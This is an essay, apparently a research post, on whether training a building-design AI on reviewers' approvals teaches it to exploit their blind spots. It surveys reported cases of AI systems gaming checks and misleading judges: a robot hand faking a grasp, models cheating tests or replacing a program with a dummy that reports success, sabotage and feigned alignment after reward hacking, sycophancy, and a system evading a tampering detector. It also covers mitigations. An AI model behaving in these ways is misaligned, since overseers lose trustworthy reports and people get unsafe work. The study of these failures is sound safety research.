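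The findings about argument depend most on what the models had already read. Wen and colleagues' models invented statistics and picked out misleading quotations, and Wei and colleagues' models invented evidence. A system that had never read an argument would be unlikely to do any of this, and a designer that returns only walls and stairs can't include an argument in its output. If the firm also has the designer write supporting documents, training on approvals could gradually teach it which ones work, but it would start with almost no knowledge of how to argue.

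The programs that passed simple tests depend much less on human text. The researchers had built the reward by watching evaluators at work, so it carried information about how people check programs. A designer could learn the same kind of thing from verdicts alone, for example that no reviewer measures the courtyard windows. Tangled designs are a less certain case, because a designer can produce complicated geometry without having read anything, but the language models had already seen a lot of tangled code and could write it from the start.

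Learning from human text probably also affects how quickly deceptive drawings become common, because training can only reinforce what a system already tries occasionally. A language model makes plausible mistakes from the start, while a designer that knows only physics has to produce a deceptive drawing by chance before approval can reinforce it.

The best evidence that a system can learn to fool its judges without knowing anything about people is the simulated robot hand that only appeared to grasp a ball. According to OpenAI, the software began with random actions, so it had no human text to draw on. OpenAI solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped the people watching judge depth. This is a single anecdote from a simple task, but it is consistent with Lang and colleagues' proof, which does not require the trained system to know anything about its judges.

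A designer ignorant of people would therefore lose most of its ability to persuade, but training on approvals could still teach it to exploit.

### The slower loop

A firm that doesn't train on approvals can still push the designer towards whatever passes. Its developers withdraw a version whose designs reviewers keep sending back, repair it and release another. Its customers compare pass rates and buy the version with the highest. Kumar and Garrabrant consider this outer loop weaker than training, partly because training applies pressure more often.

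*Validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, supports this view with a calculation. Suppose one in ten ideas for training an AI produces a good system, and developers have a test that good systems pass 90% of the time and bad ones 10% of the time. If they discard any system that fails and start again with another idea, a system that passes is good with probability 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.09), or 50%. If they instead train the system to pass, and hiding a fault takes only a small change to the weights, training makes detectable faults undetectable and the probability stays at about 10%.

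This comparison assumes that each new idea succeeds or fails independently. A commenter on the essay objected that ideas for training AI probably succeed or fail together, as versions of the designer would if they all left out moisture. Developers also usually patch the version that failed instead of starting from scratch, which is closer to training than to trying an independent new version.

Counting verdicts gives a rough test of Kumar and Garrabrant's claim. The rerun by Chandna and colleagues used 30,000 scored answers over 536 updates. The other two rows below describe invented firms that get 22 verdicts on each project.

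| | Verdicts | Updates | Verdicts per update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training against a reward model, one run | 30,000 | 536 | 56 |
| Firm with 50 projects and one new version a year | 1,100 | 1 | 1,100 |
| Vendor with 5,000 projects and monthly versions, one year | 110,000 | 12 | about 9,200 |

The outer loop uses more verdicts per update than training does, and at a large vendor it uses more in total. Training is stronger because it updates far more often and credits each verdict to the design that earned it. In the outer loop, a firm that only compares pass rates reduces a year of verdicts to one choice between versions, which carries at most one bit of information if there are two versions.

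That makes it hard to select for a subtle flaw. If one version draws the rotting wall in 5% of its designs and another never does, the approval rates from before give them pass rates of 90.25% and 90%. To detect that difference with reasonable confidence (two standard errors), a firm would need about 114,000 projects from each version. A three-point difference would need only about 900. A firm that simply picks the version with the higher pass rate will still favour the rotting wall very slightly, but the choice will usually depend on chance.

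Debugging can exert much more pressure than these numbers suggest, because a developer can learn from a single correction letter which wall the reviewer disliked and stop the designer from drawing it. Finding and fixing the cause improves the designer, but removing only what the reviewer noticed may leave the defect in a form that nobody notices. One such repair could do as much harm as many rounds of training.

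### When the loops converge

Kumar and Garrabrant seem to be right about a firm with a few dozen projects and a yearly release. Their claim is weaker for a vendor with thousands of projects, which can detect smaller differences between versions and has more rejected designs to learn from. It is also weaker for a vendor that releases often. Choosing the better of two versions can at most double the chance that the winner has a given flaw, but ten choices in a row could multiply a small chance by up to 1,024 if each pair descends from the previous winner.

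Plan review limits how fast the designer can be trained, since 536 updates at a month each would take 45 years. Staggering projects lets the firm update more often, but the verdicts still arrive a month after the design, a delay that a surrogate reviewer removes.

In software, the two loops have almost merged. Cursor's *Real-time RL for Composer* describes a coding assistant whose developers release a version, turn users' responses into rewards, train on them and release again, as often as every five hours. According to daily.dev's *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, the assistant learned to avoid bad scores by issuing broken commands and by asking unnecessary questions to put off making edits. A building-design AI might similarly learn to leave a difficult joint out of the drawings, to be settled later, so that reviewers could not object to it.

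The outer loop can also fail to catch what training has done. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users excessively. OpenAI's *Expanding on sycophancy* explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Before a release, the company also compares versions on a small number of users, partly by those same ratings. Some testers thought the model seemed slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because the users had reacted positively, according to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*. The newsletter Interconnects estimates that OpenAI had hundreds of signals to check before the release. OpenAI withdrew the update after users complained, but it would take years for people to complain about damp joists in a building.

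Buyers' choices can also lead vendors to train on reviewers' verdicts. Suppose one vendor keeps those verdicts out of its designer's training and a competitor doesn't. The competitor's designs will probably pass more often, partly because many of them are better. A builder who pays for every month of delay will prefer that product, and can't tell how much of the higher pass rate comes from flaws that reviewers miss.

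## Whether learning to pass review amounts to a model of people

A design AI trained on reviewers' verdicts will probably pass review more often. Its makers then have to work out whether it has learned about buildings, about reviewers or about people in general. They had several reasons for keeping it ignorant of people, and what it has learned may undermine one of them without affecting the others.

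### Three things a designer might acquire

The smallest change is a tendency to produce designs that pass. For example, training on approvals might lead the designer to make courtyard windows 14 inches wide, since no reviewer measures them. Inside the designer, this may be just one number, the usual width of a courtyard window. Similarly, the digital moths that blue jays hunted contained nothing that predicted what a jay would do.

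A designer might also learn to predict whether one office would approve a given drawing. It could use these predictions to compare drawings before returning one, including kinds of drawing that the applicant had never filed. Under Kumar and Garrabrant's definition this is a human model, but a narrow one. It covers the responses of about six review teams to drawings of small apartment buildings, but not their responses to flattery, threats or forged certificates.

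The most the design AI could learn from review would be general knowledge of human psychology and institutions, such as that busy people skim long documents, that officials tend to trust a professional seal, and that a reviewer has a manager who takes complaints. It could use this knowledge to work out how to win over a reviewer it had never encountered.

Repeated submission alone gives the designer none of these, because the firm can file variants until one passes and leave the designer unchanged. If the firm keeps a library of approved details, the tendency to pass builds up in the library. If it releases whichever version of the designer has the highest pass rate, the tendency builds up in the designer, though slowly. Training on approvals produces the tendency much faster and may also produce a predictor. A firm that trains against a reward model or runs designs through a surrogate reviewer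 has a predictor from the start, but that predictor is separate from the designer, and everyone knows what it is.

Correction comments could teach the designer to predict reviewers' decisions sooner than bare verdicts would. They are also the most likely source of general knowledge about people, because they give reasons. But a designer that can read comments in English or write its own supporting documents has almost certainly learned from a huge amount of human writing, so its makers had given up on keeping it ignorant of people before review began. If the applicant converts each comment into a required measurement before passing it on, the designer can correct the plan without seeing the reviewer's reasons.

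### Evidence that a system can learn to predict its checker

It is hard to tell from its drawings whether a designer has a predictor or only a tendency, since both produce narrow courtyard windows. Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, looked for the difference in language models that write programs. They rewarded the models for passing automatic tests with three known loopholes, and used a more complete set of tests to see which programs really worked. One loophole let a program return an object that counts as equal to whatever the test compares it with.

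During training, Beigi and colleagues repeatedly showed the model a fixed set of programs and asked whether each one solved its problem, whether the tests would accept it, and how it could pass without being right. In the model they studied most closely, judgements of correctness improved at about step 27, predictions about the tests at step 47, and explanations of loopholes at step 103. Frequent cheating began only at about step 164.

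At step 180 the researchers copied the model and changed the tests. When they closed two of the three loopholes, the cheating moved to the one left open, which accounted for 85 to 91% of all cheating. When they rewarded only programs that really worked, cheating fell from 40% of programs to 3%, but the model could still explain the loopholes when asked. After they restored the faulty tests, frequent cheating returned within 22 steps.

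So a system can learn to predict its checker as a by-product of training, and can keep the predictor after the cheating stops. Beigi and colleagues also have some evidence that the model used the predictor. When they suppressed the internal activity associated with these abilities, the share of programs that cheated fell by 26 percentage points, while the model's coding ability barely changed. If the apartment designer has a similar predictor, a city that starts to measure courtyard windows will get wider windows, but the designer may still contain information about the city's other blind spots.

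The checker in this experiment was a program, though, and the models had already been trained on a lot of text about software tests. The apartment designer has been trained on no text and cannot answer questions. It may not represent approval as related to people at all. In its training data, each drawing comes with a strength, a heat loss and an approval mark of 1 or 0, and a predictor of the mark could look much like a predictor of heat loss. This would make it hard for overseers to check whether the designer is modelling people.

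### What the ignorance was for

Ignorance was meant to stop the system from manipulating people and to keep human review an independent audit.

Garrabrant later gave another reason, calling it the true one that the original essay had failed to get across. Safe reasoning about people is very hard to separate from dangerous reasoning about people, but reasoning about people may be much easier to separate from reasoning about something like transistors. If a system should think only about transistors, overseers who find it thinking about people know that something has gone wrong without having to judge whether the thought was safe.

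The further dangers that Kumar and Garrabrant list have little to do with building permits. For example, a criminal could threaten to harm people to extort a system that cares about them. The other three purposes fare as follows.

| What the designer has acquired | Unable to manipulate people? | Review still an independent audit? | Any thought about people clearly out of bounds? |
|---|---|---|---|
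| Tendency to produce designs that pass | Yes | No, for flaws this office misses | Yes |
| Predictor of one office's verdicts | Mostly | No, for flaws this office misses | Doubtful |
| General knowledge of people | No | No, even with new reviewers | No |

The top row shows that an audit can stop being independent while the other two purposes are still met. In the earlier insulated wall example, fifty rounds of training on approvals raised the share of walls that rot the joists from 5% to 44%. The probability that an approved wall is sound therefore fell from about 95% to 55%, a bigger drop than the one from 90% to 60% that made human models look dangerous.

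The only change inside this designer was how much insulation it puts in a brick wall. It cannot persuade a reviewer of anything, and overseers who inspected it for thoughts about people would correctly find none. Even so, the reviewers' approvals could no longer be trusted.

A predictor gives the designer slightly more scope, because the designer can use it to pick drawings that look sound but have flaws this office will miss. This is closer to manipulation than using a fixed window width, but the designer can still influence reviewers only through drawings, and it cannot predict how they would respond to anything else.

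The "Doubtful" in the last column has two reasons behind it. First, a predictor of approval may look like an ordinary engineering quantity, so overseers may not recognise it. Second, a firm that trains on approvals has to expect and tolerate a predictor, so its overseers must decide which predictions are acceptable. "This window will pass because it opens 20 inches" seems fine, but "this window will pass because it faces the courtyard" does not. The overseers must again separate good reasoning about people from bad, which Garrabrant hoped to avoid.

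Kumar and Garrabrant advise developers to decide early whether a system will model people, because it is best to do it very well or not at all. Training on approvals gives the design AI a partial model of people, since it learns where reviewers don't look but not why anyone would want to climb out of a window.

Shah made two objections to the argument about audits. The first was that an audit checks whether a design suits people, so a system that passes must already have some information about what people want, which is a human model of sorts. Shah also thought that losing independent audits would matter far less than whether developers had trained the system well.

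The apartment designer has information of the kind Shah describes, since the height of a stair reflects the length of human legs, but that information doesn't reveal what reviewers overlook. An audit suffers when the system adapts to the checker's mistakes, and a designer can know many facts about human bodies without having adapted to those mistakes. The other objection is about AI safety as a whole and may be right there. It is weaker for a building where the designer's physics leaves out moisture, because better training on the same physics would not reveal the rot, and somebody else would have to catch it.

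### How much a system learns from the people who check it

Shah thinks a system's task matters more than the source of its feedback, and imagines a scale with sales and marketing at one end and purely technical work at the other. Shah expects a system trained to make better transistors to learn mostly about transistors, even with a person in the loop, though it might also learn how people think about transistors.

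For an apartment designer, this seems right about the amount of information. The designer needs to know a great deal of physics and geometry to draw a building that stands up, and only a little knowledge about reviewers could improve its pass rate further. But that little can be enough to spoil an audit. Whether an office measures courtyard windows is at most one bit of information, yet a designer that knows the office doesn't measure them can get every narrow one approved. The small extra that Shah mentions, knowledge of how people think about the subject, includes reviewers' blind spots.

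Garrabrant replied that oversight gives the system rich information about people even when the task does not. Training a system to match people's answers to a wide range of questions rewards it for predicting them. Garrabrant regards predicting people as very similar to manipulating them, in the sense that someone looking inside the system would struggle to tell which it was doing. This does not imply that a predictor is likely to become a manipulator by itself.

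Garrabrant also allowed an exception for cases where people answer by following a procedure with nothing especially human about it, and thinking about people does not help predict the result. Training on those answers gives a system no reason to model people, though Garrabrant thought a lot would have to go right for this to work.

Plan review includes both kinds of answer. Checking a bedroom window's size against the code only takes measurement, but deciding which windows to measure, or whether an unfamiliar wall is equivalent to a standard one, takes judgement. Shah's picture fits the measurements better, and Garrabrant's fits the judgements better. Even the judgements are all about buildings, though, so a system could not learn from them how to frighten somebody, however many it saw.

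The two were closer by the end of their 2021 discussion than these positions suggest. Shah began with a stronger claim and conceded the point about feedback on process. Both doubted that avoiding human models would work as an overall plan for safe AI. Shah thought the oversight-based approach was more than 100 times as likely to work and would not have put resources into the alternative. Garrabrant was dissatisfied with every approach and wanted more people to explore a neglected one.

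Shah also argued that ignorance of people is fairly reassuring in a system somewhat smarter than humans, but less so in a far smarter one. Such a system, if it had its own goals, might seek more resources, which would give it reason to study the world, including people, and it could learn about them quickly. The apartment designer is at the modest end of this range, where Shah thought avoiding human models carried the lower risk.

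Paul Christiano, who also worked on the Atari experiment, considered a different problem in 2021. A system trained to answer questions might learn to predict what a person would say instead of answering honestly. Developers could try to prevent this by hiding information about people from the system, so that answering honestly would be easier to learn than predicting people. Christiano thought some information would inevitably leak, because anything people have made reveals something about how they think, and the system could use that information to predict its trainers.

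Christiano's broader worry was about security through obscurity, which means relying on an opponent's ignorance of how a defence works. Hiding a fixed set of facts from increasingly capable machine learning systems looks like this kind of defence. Christiano preferred methods that would work even if the system understood people well. But Christiano granted that moderate leaks might be harmless, and would have reconsidered hiding information if other approaches had failed.

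In plan review, the verdicts themselves leak information about the reviewers to the designer. If the large vendor in the earlier comparison trains on its 110,000 verdicts a year, it cannot expect the reviewers' blind spots to stay secret for long. Keeping the designer ignorant of psychology is more realistic, because verdicts on drawings reveal little about it. Christiano's objection therefore seems strong against relying on ignorance to keep audits independent, but weaker against relying on it to prevent manipulation, at least for a designer of modest ability.

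Leaks are also difficult to measure. The designer's makers could train a second program to extract facts about people from the designer's internal states. If that program already contains information about people, its correct answers don't show that the facts came from the designer. If it starts with no such information and gets little training, it may miss facts that the designer stores in an unfamiliar form.

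### Whether exploiting one judge leads to wider misconduct

So far the damage has been limited to the office whose verdicts the designer learned from. Experiments on language models give some reason to think it might spread. Exploiting a reviewer is roughly what researchers call reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score through a fault in the scoring instead of by doing the task. In some experiments, language models that learned to hack rewards also began to misbehave in unrelated ways, an effect known as emergent misalignment.

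The best-known case comes from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues there reported that models that had learned to cheat in the company's own coding exercises went on to sabotage work, cooperate with malicious users and pretend to share their developers' aims. Yudelson and Ivanov (2026), in *Reward hacking without egregious misalignment*, describe the result as strong and consistent across all of Anthropic's tests. They also discuss School of Reward Hacks, a 2025 project in which Taylor and colleagues trained models on short conversations where an assistant games its instructions. The gaming spread to new tasks, and some, but not all, of the models became misaligned in other ways.

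Attempts to repeat Anthropic's result have had mixed success. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, used publicly available models at the UK government's AI Security Institute. The models cheated reliably once told of the loopholes, but their wider misconduct was inconsistent. In one version, models that learned to cheat after reading invented articles about the loopholes misbehaved in 6 to 13% of cases on average across six tests. Much of this came from one test, in which the models could gain influence by framing a human colleague and did so 15 to 65% of the time.

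Yudelson and Ivanov trained two large models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b, on varied coding exercises with loopholes they did not mention to the models. Both models learned to cheat often, and GPT-OSS even replaced one of the computer's basic programs with a dummy that always reported success. The cheating carried over to some new exercises, but the models showed almost no wider misconduct, and their scores on Anthropic's six tests for it stayed close to zero.

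Yudelson and Ivanov suspect that the models had learned a set of tricks, not a new character. Both models were capable of becoming misaligned more widely, and did so when trained directly on examples of bad behaviour. A commenter on their post says that several earlier attempts to get wider misconduct from reward hacking failed and went unpublished, so the published record may overstate how often reward hacking leads to it. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports a similar result for a version of OpenAI's o3-mini trained to cheat on software tests. It scored 0% on the main test of misalignment, although it became more deceptive about its use of tools.

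The effect of learning to cheat on a model's wider behavior seems to depend on whether the model treats the cheating as acceptable. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained a language model on 103 coding problems with deliberately wrong tests, and found that misalignment rose as the model learned to cheat. When they repeated the training with an instruction that cheating was acceptable in this case, the model still cheated but ended up about as well behaved as models that had never learned to cheat. Golechha and colleagues saw no measurable benefit from such instructions in their models, so the remedy may not work in general.

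Beigi and colleagues link a model's wider misconduct to how well it predicts the checker. The better a version of their model could explain the loopholes, the more often it gave misaligned answers to questions unrelated to code. This relation accounted for 77% of the variation between versions. Both quantities rose during training, so they might share a cause, although the ability to explain loopholes rose about 45 steps earlier.

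### Why language models do not settle the case

Several studies trace the spread of misalignment to something a designer ignorant of people would lack. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) compared a model's internal activity when it read the same text as the words of a reckless speaker and of a cautious one. Before any harmful training, the difference followed a similar pattern in four unrelated subjects. After Nadaf trained the model on bad advice, it gave misaligned answers 27.7% of the time, but when Nadaf blocked the pattern throughout training, it gave none.

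On this account, a language model learns from its training text to represent different kinds of speaker. Training it on one sort of bad behaviour makes it act like a speaker who would do that and other bad things too. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) cites related evidence of a "toxic persona feature" that responds to quotations from morally questionable characters in a model's training text. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) found that reward hacking spreads further if the model learns it in a role close to its usual one. For a model in the role of a competitor, a measure of how narrowly the hacking stayed confined fell from 34.6 points to 2.0 when the role was brought closer to the usual one.

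The apartment designer has read no quotations and represents no speakers. It has no concept of a villain that designing a narrow courtyard window could lead it to imitate, so it should not develop wider misconduct in this way. The evidence is not conclusive, since Nadaf studied one model, which had already learned to follow instructions, and the origin of the pattern is unknown. Blocking the pattern also stopped the model from learning the bad advice itself.

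There may be another route that needs no human content. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) trained a small model from scratch on artificial sequences of symbols. Each task had two valid answers. In one task, the model could give the last step of a sequence or the first. They trained it to give the preferred answer everywhere, then retrained it to give the other answer for one task on one type of sequence.

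The switch spread to cases that the retraining had not covered, mostly to the same task on other types of sequence and much less to different tasks. It spread more widely from tasks that the model had learned well. The experiment shows that a narrow change can spread in a system that has never seen human language, but it provides no evidence about malice, because neither answer was harmful or dishonest.

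The comparable risk for the apartment designer is that a shortcut learned in one place turns up in similar places. A designer that learned from one city's approvals to shrink courtyard windows might shrink them in every city, and perhaps other openings too. Reviewers in some of those cities will measure the courtyard and send the drawings back. Where they don't, the city will get a flaw that its own reviewers did nothing to encourage.

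No published experiment seems to have tested a designer that knows engineering but not people and whose work human reviewers judge repeatedly. Askin and colleagues' model had no human content, but it also had no judge. Beigi and colleagues' models had read human text, and their judge was software. Wen and colleagues' models, which were trained to write programs, had also read human text, but people judged the programs.

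The closest case is still the simulated robot hand that fooled human evaluators by only seeming to grasp a ball. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) attributes this to the evaluators' single viewpoint. A plan reviewer has a similar limitation, since drawings show a building only from the angles and in the sections that somebody chose to draw.

The hand had just one task, so the experiment could not show whether the trick would have spread to others. An apartment designer draws walls, stairs, joints and windows, so a shortcut has more chances to spread. If one did, it would probably produce more undersized parts in places that reviewers seldom check. It is hard to see how it would lead to anything aimed at the reviewers.

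## Ways to use human review with less pressure on the designer

A designer adapts to its reviewers through their feedback, so a firm can reduce the pressure by giving the designer less feedback. It can also bring in new reviewers, change how it trains the designer, leave some checks to machines, or measure what reviewers miss. Most of these measures work better against persuasion than against flaws that nobody sees.

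### Limits on feedback

The strictest limit is to give the designer no feedback from the review. The applicant files the apartment drawings, and if the city returns them, the firm's engineers correct them by hand. No one uses the city's approvals or comments to update the designer's weights, instructions or library of approved details, so the designer cannot learn from them.

If the designer isn't trained on reviewers' verdicts, its faults stay as they are. If 5% of its brick walls rot the joists, training on the verdicts can raise that share when reviewers miss the flaw, or lower it when they often catch it. Leaving the verdicts out of training makes most sense for flaws that reviewers are bad at catching, but a firm usually doesn't know which those are.

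The limit is also a commercial handicap. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) studied Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous chatbots' answers. When they raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%, its win rate on a test of Arena-style questions rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Some of that may be real improvement, but a vendor that ignores reviewers' verdicts would probably give up a similar advantage. The limit also doesn't stop the firm from filing variants until one passes, or its developers from reading the letters before they build the next version.

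A milder limit is to tell the designer only whether each design passed. The applicant keeps the correction letter, so the designer cannot learn from it that reviewers question unfamiliar walls. How much this helps depends on the number of verdicts. A series of k yes-or-no verdicts can come out in at most 2^k ways, so if a design chosen without feedback has probability β of landing in a reviewer's blind spot, a design chosen after k verdicts has probability at most 2^k × β. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) proves this for data sets, but the same counting works for a reviewer whose blind spots stay fixed.

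Suppose β is 1 in 10,000. After three verdicts the multiplier is 8, so the probability is at most 0.08%. After 22 verdicts, roughly the most a Seattle house would receive, the multiplier is about 4.2 million and the bound guarantees nothing. But only 254 of the possible sequences of 22 verdicts contain two refusals or fewer, so if refusals are that rare, the multiplier is 254 and the probability stays below 2.6%. A firm could get this protection by stopping the feedback after the second refusal and finishing the project by hand, but it would have to reset the designer before the next project, because otherwise the count would carry over.

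The drawback is that a bare refusal gives the designer little information about what went wrong, so it might redraw the roof when the fault was in the stairs. Each extra round also gives reviewers another chance to miss a recurring flaw. Pass-or-fail feedback therefore needs a cap on submissions.

In the invented city, allowing two tries instead of ten would cut the flawed share of approved projects from 22% to 7.6% when flaws recur. Only one sound project in 100 would fail both times, and those projects could go to a human engineer. But a firm that files in 13 cities would still get 26 tries unless the cities shared a record of what they refused.

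Singh and colleagues found a similar problem at Chatbot Arena, where Meta tested 27 private variants before releasing its Llama 4 models and some companies were allowed to publish only their best result. If variants are equally good and their scores differ only by chance, the best of 27 scores is on average 2.0 standard deviations too high, and the best of three is 0.85 too high. Singh and colleagues, several of whom work for a company that enters its own models, suggest a limit of about three variants at a time and permanent publication of every score. For buildings, the equivalent would be a public file of every refused version, which the next reviewer could read.

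The remaining option is to have an engineer at the firm read each of the reviewers' comment letters and pass on only the physical constraints to the design AI.

| Reviewer's comment | What the engineer gives the designer | What the engineer does |
|---|---|---|
| This bedroom window is too narrow | Every bedroom window, on any side, must open at least 20 inches | Checks the figure against the code |
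| This street window must open 24 inches | Nothing | Cites the code's 20 inches and contests the comment |
| Show how you accounted for moisture in this wall | Equations for moisture, and a limit on dampness at the joist ends | Checks the new calculation |
| Use a standard wall or attach a manufacturer's drawing | Nothing yet | Asks the reviewer what might go wrong with the wall |

The reviewer objected to one bedroom window facing the street and has never measured the courtyard, but the engineer's constraint covers bedroom windows on both sides, so the designer can no longer save heat by shrinking the ones facing the courtyard. Restating a comment as a general rule can fix a gap in the review that training on the same verdict would have made worse.

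This takes a skilled engineer's time on every letter, and the firm that pays the engineer also wants its permit quickly. An engineer in a hurry may relay the 24 inches because that is easier than arguing. An outsider can at least inspect a written list of constraints. Wahi notes that developers can compare versions of such text and undo a change, though a short instruction may alter a system's behaviour more than its length suggests. The engineer also sees only the problems that reviewers raise, so the designer never gets the moisture equations if no reviewer asks about moisture.

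### Fresh reviewers as a held-out test

To find out whether a system has learned its subject or only its training examples, machine learning researchers usually set aside some data, called a holdout set, and test the system on it at the end. Reviewers who have never seen the designer's work could serve the same purpose, but a holdout set loses its value if people keep consulting it and adjusting the system to the results.

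Dwork and colleagues showed this with data that contained nothing to learn. They generated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 holdout examples, each with 10,000 random measurements and a label chosen by coin toss. A simulated analyst looked for measurements that seemed related to the label, kept those that showed the same relation in the holdout set, and combined the 500 strongest into a predictor. The predictor was right over 63% of the time on the holdout set, although its true accuracy was 50%. Each chosen measurement had matched the holdout labels slightly too well by luck, and combining 500 of them added these small errors together.

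Their remedy, Thresholdout, controls the analyst's access to the holdout set. The analyst submits a result from the training data. If the holdout result is close, the analyst learns only that the two agree. If they differ by more than a threshold, which is itself slightly randomized, the analyst gets the holdout result with noise added and uses up part of a fixed budget. The answers stop when the budget runs out. In the experiment, this prevented the false 63%. In a second experiment, where 20 measurements did carry information, the analyst could still build a good predictor. The method can answer a huge number of questions, but *The Generic Holdout* (2018) points out that the number of bad guesses it can handle grows only with the square of the size of the holdout set.

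A firm could treat its in-house checker as the training data and an outside panel of reviewers as the holdout set. When the panel agrees with the checker about a design, the firm is told only that they agree. Each disagreement counts toward a fixed limit, and when the firm reaches that limit it has to find a new panel.

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes a simple attack on competitions in which entrants repeatedly submit predictions and a public leaderboard scores them against hidden answers. An entrant submits random guesses, keeps the submissions that get more than half the answers right, and takes a majority vote among them for each answer. With 4,000 hidden answers, 400 random submissions would give an apparent accuracy of about 57% with no knowledge of the subject. The entrant needs to know only whether each submission scored above or below half, so limiting feedback to pass-or-fail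 verdicts does not make it safe.

The Ladder releases a new score only if it beats the entrant's previous best by a clear margin, and otherwise repeats the old one. With k submissions and n hidden answers, its error is at most on the order of (log k / n)^(1/3). On an ordinary leaderboard, the attack produces an error on the order of √(k/n), which grows much faster with k.

The Ladder would be most useful when a vendor chooses between versions of the designer. A vendor told only about statistically clear improvements would need a vast number of projects before it had any reason to prefer a version whose pass rate was a quarter of a point higher because it designed walls that rot. The rule would also hide small real improvements, and it would not stop a flaw that raised the pass rate by several points.

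These guarantees apply only partly to human reviewers, because they depend on many independent checks and a city has few reviewers. Leaving out constants, the Ladder's error bound for 22 submissions, with scores from 0 to 1, is 0.09 with 4,000 hidden answers but 0.54 with 20 reviewers. Twenty reviewers may also provide far fewer than 20 independent checks, since 13 jurisdictions all missed the same ramp in the AutoCodes trial.

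The guarantees also assume that each entrant has one account. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the data the Ladder needs grows in proportion to the number of accounts. A vendor that tested five product lines separately against the same panel would need about five times as many reviewers.

A more basic difference is that the hidden answers in a competition are correct, while a fresh reviewer's verdict is only another opinion. It can show that the designer has adapted to the habits of one office, since someone from elsewhere may measure the courtyard windows. But if the whole profession overlooks the joists, every fresh reviewer will pass the wall, and the result will be falsely reassuring.

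Ordinary use may wear out a test slowly, which is somewhat reassuring. When Blum and Hardt applied the Ladder to 1,785 real submissions from one competition, the ranking barely changed, because the entrants had hardly overfitted. But a designer that trains on every verdict is more like the deliberate attack than like those entrants.

A city could send one in ten approved projects to a reviewer elsewhere who does not know the original verdict. For Denver, that would mean up to about 100 extra reviews a month. The city would withhold the results from the firm. If the outside reviewers find more faults with each new version of the designer while the local approval rate holds steady or rises, the designer has probably adapted to the local office.

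### Training that gives less reason to mislead

Some firms will want to train on human judgements anyway. Three methods from AI safety research are meant to allow this without rewarding a system for influencing its judge.

Decoupled approval comes from Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*. Kumar also co-wrote *Thoughts on Human Models*. The method deals with actions that corrupt the feedback itself. In ordinary training, a system takes an action and receives a score for it, so an action that inflates the score reinforces itself. Under decoupled approval, the system draws two actions independently. It carries out one and asks for a verdict on the other, k. The training software then shifts the weights in proportion to

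(δ(k) + c) ∇log p(k),

where δ(k) is the honest verdict on k, and c is whatever the action it carried out added to the score. Since c has nothing to do with k, it pushes the weights in no particular direction on average, and only the honest verdict has a lasting effect.

Uesato and colleagues tested this in a simulated 3D world where a system collected apples. The distance between two blocks stored the system's feedback, and the system could push the blocks. Ordinary training led to tampering in 78% of episodes. Rewarding each action by immediate approval cut that to 18%, and decoupling cut it to 6%, the same as for a system whose feedback did not depend on the blocks. They also tried penalising an ordinarily trained system whenever a detector caught it tampering. It learned to move each block a little at a time and still tampered in 84% of episodes, often without setting off the detector.

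In plan review, an equivalent of pushing the blocks would be a 300-page submission that tires the reviewer, who then passes whatever comes next. If the designer is trained on the reviewer's verdict on a separate design, the tired reviewer is easier on that design, whatever it is, so training doesn't reward long submissions. The drawback is that reviewers must judge drawings nobody intends to build, so the firm would have to hire its own reviewers.

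But the proof assumes that the corruption affects all verdicts equally and that approval is otherwise accurate. A narrow courtyard window improves the verdict only on the design that contains it. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption is too strong for many real settings, and here it fails where the reviewer has a blind spot.

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) calls a part of the world delicate if it is easy to manipulate and it is hard to say what state it should be in, as with a person's political beliefs. A system should not use delicate parts as a means to an end, so the method rewards it only for effects of its actions that don't pass through them. To calculate the reward, the trainer replaces the delicate part's actual state with the state it would have been in if the system had taken some default action.

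In their simplest example, a system earns points for reaching an ice cream before it melts. The long route earns 1 point and the short route earns 10, but a person is blocking the short one. An ordinary system pushes the person into a river and takes the short route. Under the path-specific objective, the trainer scores the short route as if the person were still standing there, so pushing gains nothing and the system takes the long route. If the person falls in by accident, the system will still take the short route.

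For the designer, the delicate part would be the reviewer's state of mind. The firm could score each design as if the reviewer had read a plain, standard file about it and trusted the firm as much as usual. The designer would then gain nothing by adding twelve pages of irrelevant heat calculations. Working out what the reviewer would otherwise have believed requires a model of the reviewer, which is awkward for a project meant to avoid such models. Assuming a standard set of starting beliefs is cruder but requires much less modeling.

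The method is safe only if the delicate part is also stable, meaning that it comes to little harm when nobody is trying to influence it. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt tested the method on simulated recommendation software, where it reduced the drift in users' tastes but did not stop it. Even random recommendations caused some drift. Reviewers are unstable in a similar sense, because they make mistakes that nobody induced. They approve the rotting joists without changing their minds about anything, so the method still rewards this path to approval.

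MONA, short for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, concerns plans that unfold over several steps. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, note that ordinary reinforcement learning credits each step with the rewards that follow it, so a system can learn an early step whose only purpose is to make a later one easier to fake. Under MONA, training maximises only

r_I + r_A

for each step, where r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is an overseer's estimate of how useful the step will be later. Rewards from later steps never flow back. The system can still learn long plans, but only those whose steps look sensible to the overseer in advance.

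The MONA paper compared MONA with ordinary training in three settings. In one, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. Ordinary training taught it to write correct but trivial tests. Its measured score rose, but its programs did badly on hidden tests. MONA produced better programs, though with a lower measured score.

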